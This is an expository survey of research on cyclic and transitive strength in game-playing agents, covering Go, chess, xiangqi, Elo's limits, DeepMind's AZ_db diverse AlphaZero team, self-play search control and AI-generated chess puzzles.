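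In Go, the players can signal to each other for a very long time. If the centre point of a 19×19 board is left empty and each player is given half of the other 360 points, each can send a message through the order in which it fills its own half. Each player has 180 × 179 × … × 1 possible orders, enough for about 1,094 bits, which Czarnecki and colleagues round down to 1,000. No stones are captured along the way, because every group still touches an empty point. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, with only the centre empty and Black to move. If the table requires Black to lose, Black resigns. If it requires Black to win, Black plays in the centre, filling the last empty point next to White's stones and capturing them all. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ agents.

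This proves very little about Go as people or trained programs play it. The agents use 360 moves as a code, and then one of them deliberately loses. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that a human is unlikely to play this way and that such agents are very weak, though stronger than agents that try to lose. They also accept that the theorem doesn't establish the spinning-top shape, because it shows that the middle can be enormously wide but not that the upper part is narrow.

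They made a more relevant calculation for tic-tac-toe, considering only agents that search a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycle length dropped rapidly as the search got deeper, because an agent that has found its best line of play has fewer moves it can use for signalling. The calculation covers all the agents of each kind rather than a sample, but it gives only a lower limit, which can be far from the truth. In a three-step guessing game with 161 possible agents, the theorem guarantees a cycle of just four, but the researchers counted hundreds of cycles.

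### Nash clusters and guaranteed progress

In an idealized spinning top, agents fall into layers, and every agent in a higher layer beats every agent in a lower one, so all cycles lie within layers. Real agents rarely fit this pattern, because a generally weak agent may beat a generally strong one.

Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser method, *Nash clustering*. It computes the Nash equilibrium of all the agents from their payoff matrix, and the agents with nonzero weight in that equilibrium form the top cluster. The method then removes those agents and repeats the process on the rest to form the next cluster, until no agents remain. If a payoff matrix has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

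In the four-choice game from the previous section, X beats rock, paper and scissors, so the top cluster contains X alone. Once X is removed, the equilibrium uses rock, paper and scissors equally, so they form the second cluster. A cluster's position in the order indicates its strength, and its size indicates the amount of cycling. If the agents are fully transitive and no two of them tie, every cluster has one member. An agent in a lower cluster can still beat an agent in a higher one, but the higher cluster as a whole never does worse than the lower one in relative population performance.

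A population can guarantee progress if it contains every agent in some cluster, because any new agent that training produces and that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster.

To see why, suppose the new agent belonged to the same cluster or a lower one. It would then have been among the remaining agents when the method computed that cluster's equilibrium, and none of those agents can beat the equilibrium on average. But the new agent beats every agent in the equilibrium mixture, so it also beats the mixture. This is a contradiction, so the method must have removed the new agent earlier, as part of a higher cluster.

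If the population contains only rock, for example, training may add paper, which is in the same cluster. If it contains rock, paper and scissors, only X beats all three.

The guarantee applies to only one step. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that covering one cluster ensures that the next agent is better, but the population may then fail to cover any cluster further up. The theorem also assumes that training can find an agent that beats every member of the population. Nobody knows in advance how large the clusters are. Czarnecki and colleagues note that finding the exact size of the widest layer would require searching the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

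### Simulated agents on tiny boards

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, so Czarnecki and colleagues had to work with samples. They sampled strategies for tic-tac-toe, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They also analysed an existing payoff matrix of 900 AlphaStar agents. They did not simulate chess, and their larger Go board had 16 points, compared with 361 on a full-sized board.

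For each board game, the researchers set up 2,000 agents. Most used a classical search that looks up to nine moves ahead and plays at random if it can't see the end of the game. Each search depth came in 50 versions with different random choices. Another 150 agents used Monte Carlo tree search with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations per move. No agent used a neural network or learned anything. Every pair played two games, with each agent moving first once. After the researchers removed agents with identical results, about 1,000 per game remained on average.

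All these games showed the predicted shape. In 3×3 Go, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank quickly at lower and higher strengths, although some of the strongest clusters still had several members. Colonel Blotto did not fit the pattern, because its clusters kept growing as the agents got stronger.

The researchers then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. Each population started with the weakest agents in the sample. At each step, the simulation replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the current population on average. If several agents qualified, it took the weakest. The researchers chose this pessimistic rule to offset the sample's bias towards strong agents and to resemble training methods that improve in small steps.

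Small populations cycled in all of these games. Somewhat larger ones got stronger before also getting stuck in a cycle. Above a critical size, which varied by game, the population reached the best agents in almost all the experiments. A single agent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population was large enough in the disc game, which is purely cyclic.

The theorem about clusters doesn't fully explain this result. It requires each new agent to beat every member of the population, whereas the simulated learner only had to beat them on average. It could do that by beating a few members by a wide margin and losing narrowly to the rest. The learner also picked from a fixed list of agents, so the simulation is weak evidence of how many networks a real training program would need.

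The shape of the top partly depends on which agents were sampled. Of the 2,000 agents, 900 were trying to lose, and the researchers included them to fill in the lower half. More seriously, an appendix to the paper obtains a spinning top from random numbers alone. Each imaginary agent gets a random strength from a bell curve, and its result against another agent is the difference in strength plus a random amount for that pairing. Most agents have nearly average strength, so the random amounts often outweigh the small differences between them, and cycles are most common in the middle. A spinning top therefore doesn't show that styles of play counter one another, because many similar agents and some randomness can produce the same shape.

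Cycles occur among stronger Go agents, including trained networks on a 9×9 board and, in at least one case, superhuman agents. Results from a 3×3 board can't show how common cycles are among these stronger agents.

### A billion chess games

Sanjaya and colleagues wanted to know whether people's games have the same structure as games between programs. Programs set to a low level don't necessarily play like weak humans, so the earlier results might not apply to people. They collected more than a billion game records from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS). They analysed a sample of the Lichess games, 120,000 from each month or 1.44 million a year, along with the FICS games from 2019.

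Most pairs of players never play each other, so a payoff matrix of individual players would be almost empty. The researchers instead divided the players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a single strategy. To compare two bands, they averaged the results of all games in which White came from one band and Black from the other, did the same with the colours reversed, and took the mean of the two averages.

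They measured cycling by the size of the Nash clusters and by the number of three-member cycles that each band belonged to. The second measure is quick to calculate. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever the row band beats the column band and a 0 everywhere else. Each number on the diagonal of A³ counts the ways to get from one band back to itself in three steps, each going from a band to one it beats. For rock-paper-scissors, each of these numbers is 1.

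Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. This pattern held in every year of Lichess games from 2013 to 2020 and on the other server. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran the pessimistic learner on the chess data, it reached the top with populations of 50 or more members. The largest clusters were about that size.

"Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess" suggests that cycles may be one reason why many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700. To improve, a player at that level would have to learn to handle many counter-strategies, for instance by studying more openings. The evidence that players get stuck there is a few forum threads and the fact that most ratings fall in this range. But most ratings would fall somewhere in the middle even if everyone were improving steadily, because new players keep joining at the bottom.

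A more basic problem is that a rating band can mix players with different styles, so averaging results by band can hide cycles between those styles. Suppose players rated around 1500 are divided equally into attackers, defenders and tricksters, who beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. If players rated around 1550 are divided in the same way, the average result between the two bands shows only the 50-point difference in rating, because the wins and losses from the cycle cancel out.

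The method can also produce cycles that aren't real. A cycle of rating bands requires at least one lower band to outscore a higher one. When two bands are 10 points apart, the higher one should score about 51.4%, and it would take roughly 5,000 games to distinguish that reliably from 50%. With fewer games, the lower band will often come out ahead by luck. When Czarnecki and colleagues added random errors to a perfectly transitive Elo table, the clusters grew considerably. Sanjaya and colleagues don't report how many cycles they would expect from chance alone, so it is hard to tell how many of theirs are real.

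Empty cells in the table are another problem. If the sample contained no games between two bands with a given choice of colours, the researchers filled in the score that the Elo formula predicts. That formula always favours the higher rating, so the filled-in results are transitive by construction. Very weak and very strong players are rare, so the bands at both ends of the scale probably have the most empty cells. The spinning top may therefore be narrow at its ends partly because of the formula, while the middle relies more on actual games, where luck can reverse small differences.

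The finding about populations of 50 has the same weaknesses because it comes from the same table. The 50 members are also rating bands, so the designer of a chess program can't use the number to decide how many agents to keep.

### Xiangqi

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It took just over 10,000 games from the website PlayOK, grouped the players into rating bands and used Elo ratings to fill empty cells. Cycles were again most common at middling ratings.

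This is weak support for the chess result. With 50 bands, for example, there would be 1,225 pairs, with an average of about eight games each. Many cells would then be empty or determined by one or two lucky wins. A replication that uses the same method on much less data is also likely to reproduce any errors the method causes.

Li and colleagues have more direct evidence from trained agents. They saved three versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program during self-play and had each pair play at least 100 games. The first version beat the second with probability 0.62, the second beat the third with 0.54, and the third apparently beat the first with 0.63. (The paper's text names the wrong winner for the last pairing, but the researchers present the three as a cycle.) The cycle requires all three results to hold, and the 0.54 is the least certain. If two equal players play 100 games without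 draws, a given player will win at least 54 about a quarter of the time. The cycle may well be real, but 100 games are too few to establish it.

The researchers then trained JiangJun, a program that combines PSRO with AlphaZero-style search. To make room for new agents, it removes the agent with the least weight in the population's Nash equilibrium. JiangJun beat a standard AlphaZero-style xiangqi program in 60% of games after 227,000 training steps and in 85% after 726,000. Extra training could account for some of the improvement.

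Li and colleagues also estimated exploitability by training new agents to beat each program. After about 150,000 training steps, the attackers won 8.41% of their games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the AlphaZero-style program, so JiangJun was harder to exploit with this amount of training. But a true best response would at least break even, since it could play its opponent's own strategy. Unless most of the other games were draws, these attackers were far from optimal, and the figures may greatly understate how exploitable both programs are.

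### Transitive but not additive

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that games such as chess are largely transitive, but that Elo can rank players wrongly even when they form no cycles. Elo assumes that advantages add up, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, measured in rating points or log-odds. Players can be perfectly transitive without meeting this condition. Two of the three researchers also worked on the spinning-top paper.

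The following example has the form they use, with each row giving one player's expected scores:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| **B** | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| **C** | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 |

A beats B and C, and B beats C, so there is no cycle. But A wins narrowly, while B beats C by a wide margin. If all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks the players by total score and puts B first, about 77 points ahead of A. It then predicts that A will score 39% against B, when A actually scores 55%. Someone who saw only the failed prediction might suspect a cycle.

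Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. When the game is transitive, the probability that player i beats player j is

P = σ(vᵢ vⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ))

where σ converts log-odds into a probability and every v is positive. The player with the higher u is always the favourite. A high v means that a player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. In a more general form, the same model can describe a ring of players.

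They prove that any payoff matrix, expressed in log-odds, is a sum of such components, and that at most one component is transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive, so such a game can still have cycles in its smaller components.

The chess analysis used 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated 2400 or above met one rated 2200 or above. It counted each player as a separate agent, which avoided the problem of treating a rating band as a style. When the analysis included only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the main component was fully transitive. In StarCraft II, the result was less transitive, even with only pairs that had played more than 200 games.

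Chess looked fully transitive only after the researchers discarded pairs that had played too few games, which fits the suspicion that small samples create false cycles. However, a higher threshold also changes which players are in the data, and people who have met 80 times on a website may be unusual. A cycle of three can show up only if each pair among the three players has met that often.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Bertrand and colleagues studied elite players, among whom the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles. They also applied their method to the earlier paper's payoff matrices and found that Go and AlphaStar were mostly transitive, while Blotto and a small poker game were cyclic. When agents differ widely in strength, a ranking can explain most results even if many agents of nearly equal strength beat one another in cycles. Training that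 improves agents in small steps mostly compares agents of nearly equal strength, so cycles can affect it more than their share of the payoff matrix suggests.

### Recent statistical tests

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model behind Elo on eight datasets, including games by 185,000 chess players and 426,000 Go players. They split each dataset in two, estimated ratings from one part, and checked whether those ratings improved predictions for the other part beyond what ratings fitted directly to that part achieved. If the Elo model were correct, the ratings from the first part should add nothing. They improved predictions on all eight datasets, and for both chess and Go the probability of such a result by chance was below one in ten billion.

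This shows that the Elo model is wrong, but not that players form cycles. The model can fail because people's skill changes over time, or because advantages may not add up, as in the example of A, B and C. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) split results into transitive and cyclic parts, much as Balduzzi and colleagues do. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), they explain that a poor fit implies some cyclic part, but that cycles appear only when this part outweighs the transitive one.

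Tang and colleagues also compared how well different rating systems predicted the next game. On their error measure, lower is better and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.693. For chess, Elo scored 0.639, and so did a version that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. TrueSkill, which ranks players by a single number, as Elo does, but also tracks how uncertain that number is, scored 0.631. For Go, Elo scored 0.644, the version that allows cycles scored 0.637 and TrueSkill scored 0.632. In both games, switching from Elo to TrueSkill reduced the error more than allowing for cycles did.

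That doesn't mean cycles are rare. A model with more numbers per player needs more games to estimate them, and the average player in these records had about 125 games in chess and 60 in Go. In the data for the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors with more than 4,600 games each, the models that allow cycles predicted best. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis of about 200 chess programs in which the Elo model fitted poorly. Tang and colleagues didn't test transitivity directly because most pairs of people in their data had never played each other. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) offers a model that doesn't assume a ranking and is designed for such sparse data.

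Most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it. If they find none, there may be no cycles, or there may be too few games to detect them. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that starts by assuming that transitivity fails somewhere, and accepts transitivity only if the results rule that out. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A wins at least half its games against B, and B at least half against C, then A wins at least half against C.

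For every group of three agents, the test measures how strongly the results contradict a cycle in each direction. If even the weakest contradiction across all groups is strong enough, the test classifies the whole set as transitive. With three agents and a 60% win rate for the stronger one in every pairing, this takes about 105 games per pair, and closer matchups need many more.

Toyoda tried the test only on simulated data. The test treats every game as a win or a loss, so using it for chess would require a way to handle draws. It also requires every pair of players to have played the same number of games. Human records don't meet that condition, but researchers can meet it by having saved agents from a training program play one another.

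## Training experiments in chess: a team rewarded for playing differently

If strong chess players form few cycles, a chess program has less need for a population to keep its training from cycling. A population could still help because equally strong players can misjudge different positions. Zahavy and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind. To build their system, AZ_db, they trained a team of AlphaZero players, rewarded them for playing differently from one another, and tried to pick the right player for each position.

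The idea already had some support from Go. *Transcendence* (2024) cites earlier work in which a diverse team of Go programs beat both single programs and uniform teams, even when its members were individually weaker.

### Ten players in one network

AZ_db uses one network for ten players, numbered 0 to 9. Along with the position, the network receives a label that identifies the player, and its move probabilities and predicted result depend on that label. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine train to raise a weighted sum:

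r = λ × result + (1 − λ) × r_d

In this sum, r_d is the diversity reward, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the result counts.

The diversity reward depends on where the players put their pieces. For each player, the program keeps a list of averages, ψ, which records how often each type of piece stands on each square in that player's games and how often the player can still castle. It then finds the teammate with the most similar list. For player i and its nearest teammate j, the reward for reaching a new position is

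r_d = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) × φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ describes the new position in the same format as the lists, d is the distance between the two lists, and ℓ is a target distance the researchers choose in advance.

The product φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ) measures how typical the position is of player i rather than its teammate, player j. It is a sum of differences, one for each piece. Suppose player i has its king on g1 in 60% of positions and player j has its king there in 40%. A king on g1 then adds 0.2 to the sum. A pawn subtracts from the sum if it is on a square where player j has a pawn more often than player i does.

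The factor in brackets controls how far apart the players move. At half the target distance it is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, so player i gains by exaggerating its habits. At the target distance it is 0, and only winning counts. At one and a half times the target distance it is −2.375, so the same habits reduce the player's reward and it drifts back towards its teammate. The formula comes from a diversity measure that gives each player 0.5d² − 0.2d⁵/ℓ³, whose slope, d(1 − (d/ℓ)³), is positive below ℓ and negative above it. Zahavy and colleagues chose this shape because simply adding a diversity bonus to the result often produces players that are either strong or different, but not both.

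Each player's objective therefore changes as its teammates learn. If the teammate also starts keeping its king on g1, the reward for that habit shrinks, and another teammate may become the nearest. A player can earn less for the same game than it did earlier in training.

The diversity reward also affects the search. A third output of the network predicts how much diversity reward is still to come, and players 1 to 9 choose moves using a weighted average of this prediction and the predicted result of the game. Each player searches as if its opponent were a copy of itself, so it can't use the opponent's label to predict the opponent's replies.

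The program chooses opponents with a version of PSRO that trains all ten players at once instead of adding them one at a time. Player i faces opponents drawn from an equilibrium mixture of players 0 to i, so player 0 only plays itself. The program learns only from player i's side of each game, because training on both sides would largely cancel the differences between the players.

For comparison, the researchers retrained AlphaZero on the same total number of games. Each player in AZ_db therefore played only a fraction as many games as AlphaZero, although their shared network learned from all the games. Training this full setup took about a week. A faster setup with five players and smaller training batches took less than a day and produced much weaker play.

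### How different the players became

The players developed different habits. Player 5 often moved its g-pawn one square and put a bishop behind it, while player 3 castled later than the others and occasionally castled queenside. Across 3,233 positions from a catalogue of openings, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each ran 400 simulations. The average was 1.26 with a single simulation and 1.65 with 100,000.

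The spinning top hypothesis would explain why variety peaked at a medium amount of search. Zahavy and colleagues also give a simpler explanation. The players trained with 400 simulations, so the diversity reward measured differences only at that level. Training another team with a different number of simulations could help decide between the two explanations.

Other work questions whether such rewards are reliable, and whether self-play produces enough variety without them. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a paper on automated testing of an ice hockey video game, reports criticism of DOMiNO, an earlier method by Zahavy's group that used the same kind of attraction and repulsion between agents. According to the critics, DOMiNO failed to find diverse behaviour in complex settings and could be unstable, because it had to estimate each agent's typical behaviour while that behaviour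 was still changing. AZ_db also uses moving averages to estimate typical behaviour, but its players did diverge, at least by the measures above.

*Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) describes an experiment with small chess agents bred by an evolutionary algorithm. When the agents played against the same model, they lost their differences in 7 to 13 generations. When they played against a different kind of opponent, they developed distinct styles. One agent opened with a knight and played short games, while another opened with the c-pawn and played long ones. The paper suggests that AlphaZero-style self-play may also suppress variety. That is a long extrapolation from such small agents, and AlphaZero itself provides some evidence against it. Separately trained copies of AlphaZero prefer different moves in some openings, and Zahavy and colleagues found that three copies together solved more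 puzzles than one.

### Choosing a player

A diverse team is useful only if something can tell which player to trust. In AZ_db, all the players search the position separately, and a rule then compares their search statistics. The researchers tried four rules, and these invented numbers show how each can pick a different player:

| Player | Visits to its favourite move | Value of its best move (Q) | Bonus for that move (U) |
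|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 400 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| **B** | 800 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| **C** | 900 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **D** | 700 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The *visits* rule picks C, whose search visited a single move most often. The *value* rule picks A, which has the highest estimated value. The *lower confidence bound* rule subtracts U, the search's bonus for rarely visited moves, from the value estimate Q. It picks B, which scores 0.26, because A's estimate is based on fewer visits and drops to 0.24.

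The *gap* rule picks the player with the lowest value among those within a margin of the highest. The margin is the largest U for any player and move. If it is 0.06, then A, B and D qualify and the rule picks D. The rule chooses the lowest because the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. The margin excludes players whose values are much lower.

The researchers compare these rules with an upper bound they call *max-over-latents* (a "latent" is their term for a player's label). This measure counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it. No rule that picks one player can do better, but a program can't use this measure to choose a move because doing so requires already knowing the solution.

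### Matches against AlphaZero

Grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose 74 opening positions that favoured one side, because games from balanced positions would mostly have ended in draws. Each player in AZ_db played AlphaZero from both sides of every opening, with 500 random seeds. The games used 400 simulations a move, which took about a tenth of a second.

Player 0 scored 54.25%, or 29.6 Elo above AlphaZero. Choosing a player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, or 50.3 Elo, and the upper bound was 60.3 Elo. Player 0 alone therefore had most of the team's advantage, even though it had no diversity reward of its own. All ten players beat AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo. Zahavy and colleagues think the players benefited from playing one another and from the more varied games in their shared training data.

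The further 20 Elo came from specialisation. Player 0 had the best overall score but wasn't the best in any single opening. Player 2 did best with White and player 9 with Black.

However, the researchers chose the team's players for these matches using hundreds of other games from the same opening against the same opponent, which a team wouldn't normally have. For each opening, they averaged every player's results against AlphaZero over the 499 seeds other than the one being scored, then applied the gap rule to those averages. Leaving out that seed makes the test a fair measure of specialisation, but the test doesn't show that AZ_db could pick the right player in an unfamiliar opening or against a new opponent.

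The comparison also involves only one training run of each system in the full setup. The standard error for each player was 0.34 percentage points, or about 2.4 Elo, but that covers variation between games, not between training runs. Two AlphaZeros trained from different random weights might differ in strength, so some of player 0's lead could be due to chance in training.

### Gains and losses on puzzles

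The researchers also tested the systems on five sets of chess problems. Here the team used only search statistics to pick a player. These are the percentages solved by the systems from the full setup, with 100 million simulations per position:

| Set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, gap rule | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenge** | 15 | 30.00 | 42.22 | 42.22 | 53.33 |
| **Penrose** | 53 | 45.28 | 50.31 | 49.69 | 54.72 |
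| **Hard Talkchess** | 200 | 66.03 | 68.41 | 77.57 | 84.20 |
| **Lichess** | 560 | 93.66 | 96.13 | 97.80 | 98.63 |
| **STS** | 1,088 | 96.96 | 96.80 | 97.19 | 99.43 |

The clearest gain was on Hard Talkchess, a collection of 200 positions that computer chess enthusiasts had found difficult for engines. The team solved about 23 more of them than AlphaZero. On STS, which tests long-term strategy, the team and AlphaZero were nearly equal. On the Penrose set, choosing among the team's players did slightly worse than always using player 0.

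With 1 million simulations, the team's lead over AlphaZero on Hard Talkchess was larger still, at 60.19% to 32.38%, but it lost on the Challenge set by 17.78% to 28.89%. Each puzzle in the Challenge set is worth 6.67 points, so the gain in the table and this loss each amount to fewer than two puzzles. The researchers ran the faster setup three times, which provides a check on luck in training. On average across those runs, choosing a player beat player 0 on all five sets, by 11.06 points on Hard Talkchess and 7.34 on Lichess.

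A team of ten also gets ten searches where AlphaZero gets one. To test whether extra attempts alone explained the gains, the researchers let player 0 search the Lichess puzzles repeatedly with different random seeds. A team of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of attempts. The amount of search doesn't fully explain the gain over AlphaZero either. On the Lichess set, the team solved 94.34% with 1 million simulations per player, slightly more than AlphaZero solved with 100 million, though AlphaZero's longer search still solved more on Hard Talkchess.

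Stockfish 15, a single program, outscored the team on all five sets when given 20 minutes a move. The puzzles therefore didn't require a team, but this result doesn't undermine the comparison between AZ_db and AlphaZero.

The researchers also tried to avoid running ten searches by choosing a player beforehand, using the network's estimates from before the search. This worked no better than always using player 0, and switching players within a single search also did poorly. In these experiments, the program could tell which player to trust only after the players had searched the position.

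In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) had more success choosing in advance. They trained ten small language models to predict the moves of ten grandmasters, then combined the best five with a learned router, which selects the two models to use most at each stage of the calculation. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the combination scored 15 percentage points more than the model they had started from, while the best single imitator gained 11.5. It also beat combinations whose members had trained on random portions of the same games, so the distinct styles seem to have helped. But these models don't search, they often lose by making illegal moves, and they faced only Stockfish's six lowest levels, so the result may not carry over to superhuman players.

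### Why elaborate matchmaking didn't help

Zahavy and colleagues compared six ways of pairing the players: self-play, random pairing, an equilibrium mixture, the rectified version of that mixture, fictitious play, and a cycle in which each player trains against the next. They ran each with and without the diversity reward, and with and without telling players who they were facing. None was consistently better than the others, and the researchers called their choice of PSRO for the main experiments arbitrary.

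They suggest that chess is transitive and so gains little from methods designed for cycles. That fits the finding that results among elite human players are largely transitive. But their experiment didn't test this explanation directly, because it scored the teams on puzzles, while training against an equilibrium mixture is meant to make players harder to beat. A matchmaking method could leave the puzzle scores unchanged and still remove a weakness that a specially trained opponent would find. The comparison also used the faster setup, with five players who shared one network, so it is weak evidence about larger populations of separate agents.

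### Starting from the puzzles

Another experiment in the same paper kept ordinary self-play but started the games from different positions. The Penrose set is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who devised a position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. White can draw this hopeless-looking position by keeping the king on light squares, because Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares. The rest of the set consists of variations and other blocked positions. AlphaZero counts as solving a position if its evaluation after searching is close enough to the correct result.

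In the altered training, half the games began from the normal starting position and half from a random puzzle in the Penrose or Challenge set. AlphaZero never saw the solutions. All these figures come from the faster setup, and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position only | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
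| Also from later positions in the solutions | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random choice of moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Varied counts towards the 50-move draw | 94.11% | 100% |

So the network could learn these positions through trial and error alone. Ordinary self-play had failed because it rarely produced similar positions. The later changes helped with a different problem, which is that many Challenge puzzles require a long series of exact moves, and an agent that gets the first one wrong never practises the rest.

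In this experiment, AlphaZero was tested on the same positions it had practised. To measure how far the learning carried over to new ones, the researchers also trained it on 36 Penrose positions and tested it on the other 17. When they split the set at random, so that variations of the same puzzle appeared in both training and testing, it solved 88.24% of the new positions. When they held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 11.76%, or 2 of 17. It had learned particular kinds of blocked position but showed little sign of having learned the general idea of a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break through.

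The size of the improvement also needs some caution, because the baseline in the first row of the table is unusually weak. The AlphaZero trained in the full setup solved 28.89% of the Challenge set and 40.88% of the Penrose set with the same 1 million simulations. Zahavy and colleagues say that the Challenge set has 15 puzzles, but all its percentages in this table fit a set of 17, with 2 or 13 solved, for example. The 3.64% for the Penrose set fits 2 of 55 positions, not 2 of 53. The sets may have changed between experiments. Neither the weak baseline nor the inconsistent counts come close to explaining a rise from almost no Penrose positions solved to almost all of them.

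People had to supply those starting positions. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) had the program collect its own. Their method, Go-Exploit, stores positions from earlier self-play games and starts some new games from one chosen at random. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) applies a similar idea to chess. Half its games start after up to eight random moves. The other half start from stored positions, with a promising move that wasn't played in the original game. The method prefers positions where the search strongly corrected the network's first evaluation.

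In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the program's mistakes. They define a position's regret as the average of (V − z)² over the rest of the game, where V is the search's evaluation of each chosen move and z is the final result. If the program keeps evaluating its moves at 0.8 and then loses (z = −1), the regret is (0.8 + 1)², or 3.24. The program stores the positions with the highest regret and restarts games from them. As it learns to judge a position correctly, the regret falls and the program returns to that position less often.

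This method averaged 77 Elo above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and Hex. Tsai and colleagues also used it to continue training an already strong 9×9 Go network, which raised the network's win rate against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, from 69.3% to 78.2%. Continued training with ordinary AlphaZero or Go-Exploit brought no improvement. The choice of practice positions seems to matter more as a program gets stronger and its mistakes become rarer.

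### Generating new puzzles

All these stored positions come from the program's own games or searches. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a network at DeepMind to compose positions from scratch. The network first learned to imitate 4 million puzzles from Lichess, writing each position as a string of characters. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for puzzles that met two conditions.

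The solution had to be unique, meaning the best move had to be much better than the second best. It also had to be counter-intuitive. The researchers measured this mainly by how deep Stockfish had to search before it found the move, and they lowered the score if the move was a capture. They chose the weights by testing how well different formulas separated 39 puzzles that people found surprising from 45 that they didn't. A position that met both conditions earned a reward of 1, other legal positions 0, and illegal ones −2.

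With only this reward, the network soon kept producing the same successful puzzle. The researchers therefore gave no reward to puzzles that were too similar to earlier ones, either on the board or in the solution. As with AZ_db's diversity reward, the objective changed during training, because each success removed the reward for similar puzzles. The network found other shortcuts, such as adding extra queens or giving the defender pointless checks that slowed Stockfish down without making the puzzle more interesting. Rules on the number of pieces and a penalty for differing too much from the original network reduced these problems.

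The share of generated positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles. Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI puzzles in a booklet, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
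| AI puzzles, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

Experienced players chose the booklet's puzzles from the 50 highest-scoring positions for each theme. Raters scored these puzzles higher than puzzles from chess books on the first three measures, though the differences in creativity and counter-intuitiveness are too small to mean much with so few puzzles and raters. Without human selection, the generated puzzles scored lower than the book puzzles on all four measures. The network could produce good puzzles, but its reward wasn't a reliable way to find them.

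*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports reviews of the booklet by three specialists, including Sadler. All three admired one puzzle, in which White leaves both rooks to be captured and then brings the queen back to a corner to prepare an attack. Otherwise they mostly chose different favourites. They found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and the collection less profound than traditional compositions. Jonathan Levitt, a grandmaster who has written about beauty in chess, thought the puzzles weren't yet good enough to win prizes.

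The generator made these puzzles for people to solve, and the researchers didn't use them to train a chess agent. Doing so would combine the two halves of the process, with one network composing starting positions and another learning from them. A generator for that purpose would probably need a different reward, because the agent doesn't necessarily evaluate a position incorrectly just because it surprises people.

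Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, made puzzle generation easier to steer. Their model generates a puzzle on a requested theme, such as a sacrifice or a rook endgame, and can complete a board on which someone has already placed a few pieces. Reinforcement learning raised the share of positions with a unique solution and the right theme from 22.37% to 42.32%. To keep the puzzles varied, the researchers gave the model a random move for each puzzle and required it to build a position in which that move was best. But the share of positions that had a unique solution and were counter-intuitive fell from 0.41% to 0.23%. An earlier run without the required moves had raised that share to 0.85%, but the researchers had to stop the run much sooner because the puzzles were becoming too alike.

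## Training experiments in Go: past versions and parallel populations

In chess, Zahavy and colleagues found that how they paired their agents made no consistent difference to puzzle scores. Go programs have chosen training opponents in several ways, and DeepMind's method became simpler from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero.

### A pool of past versions

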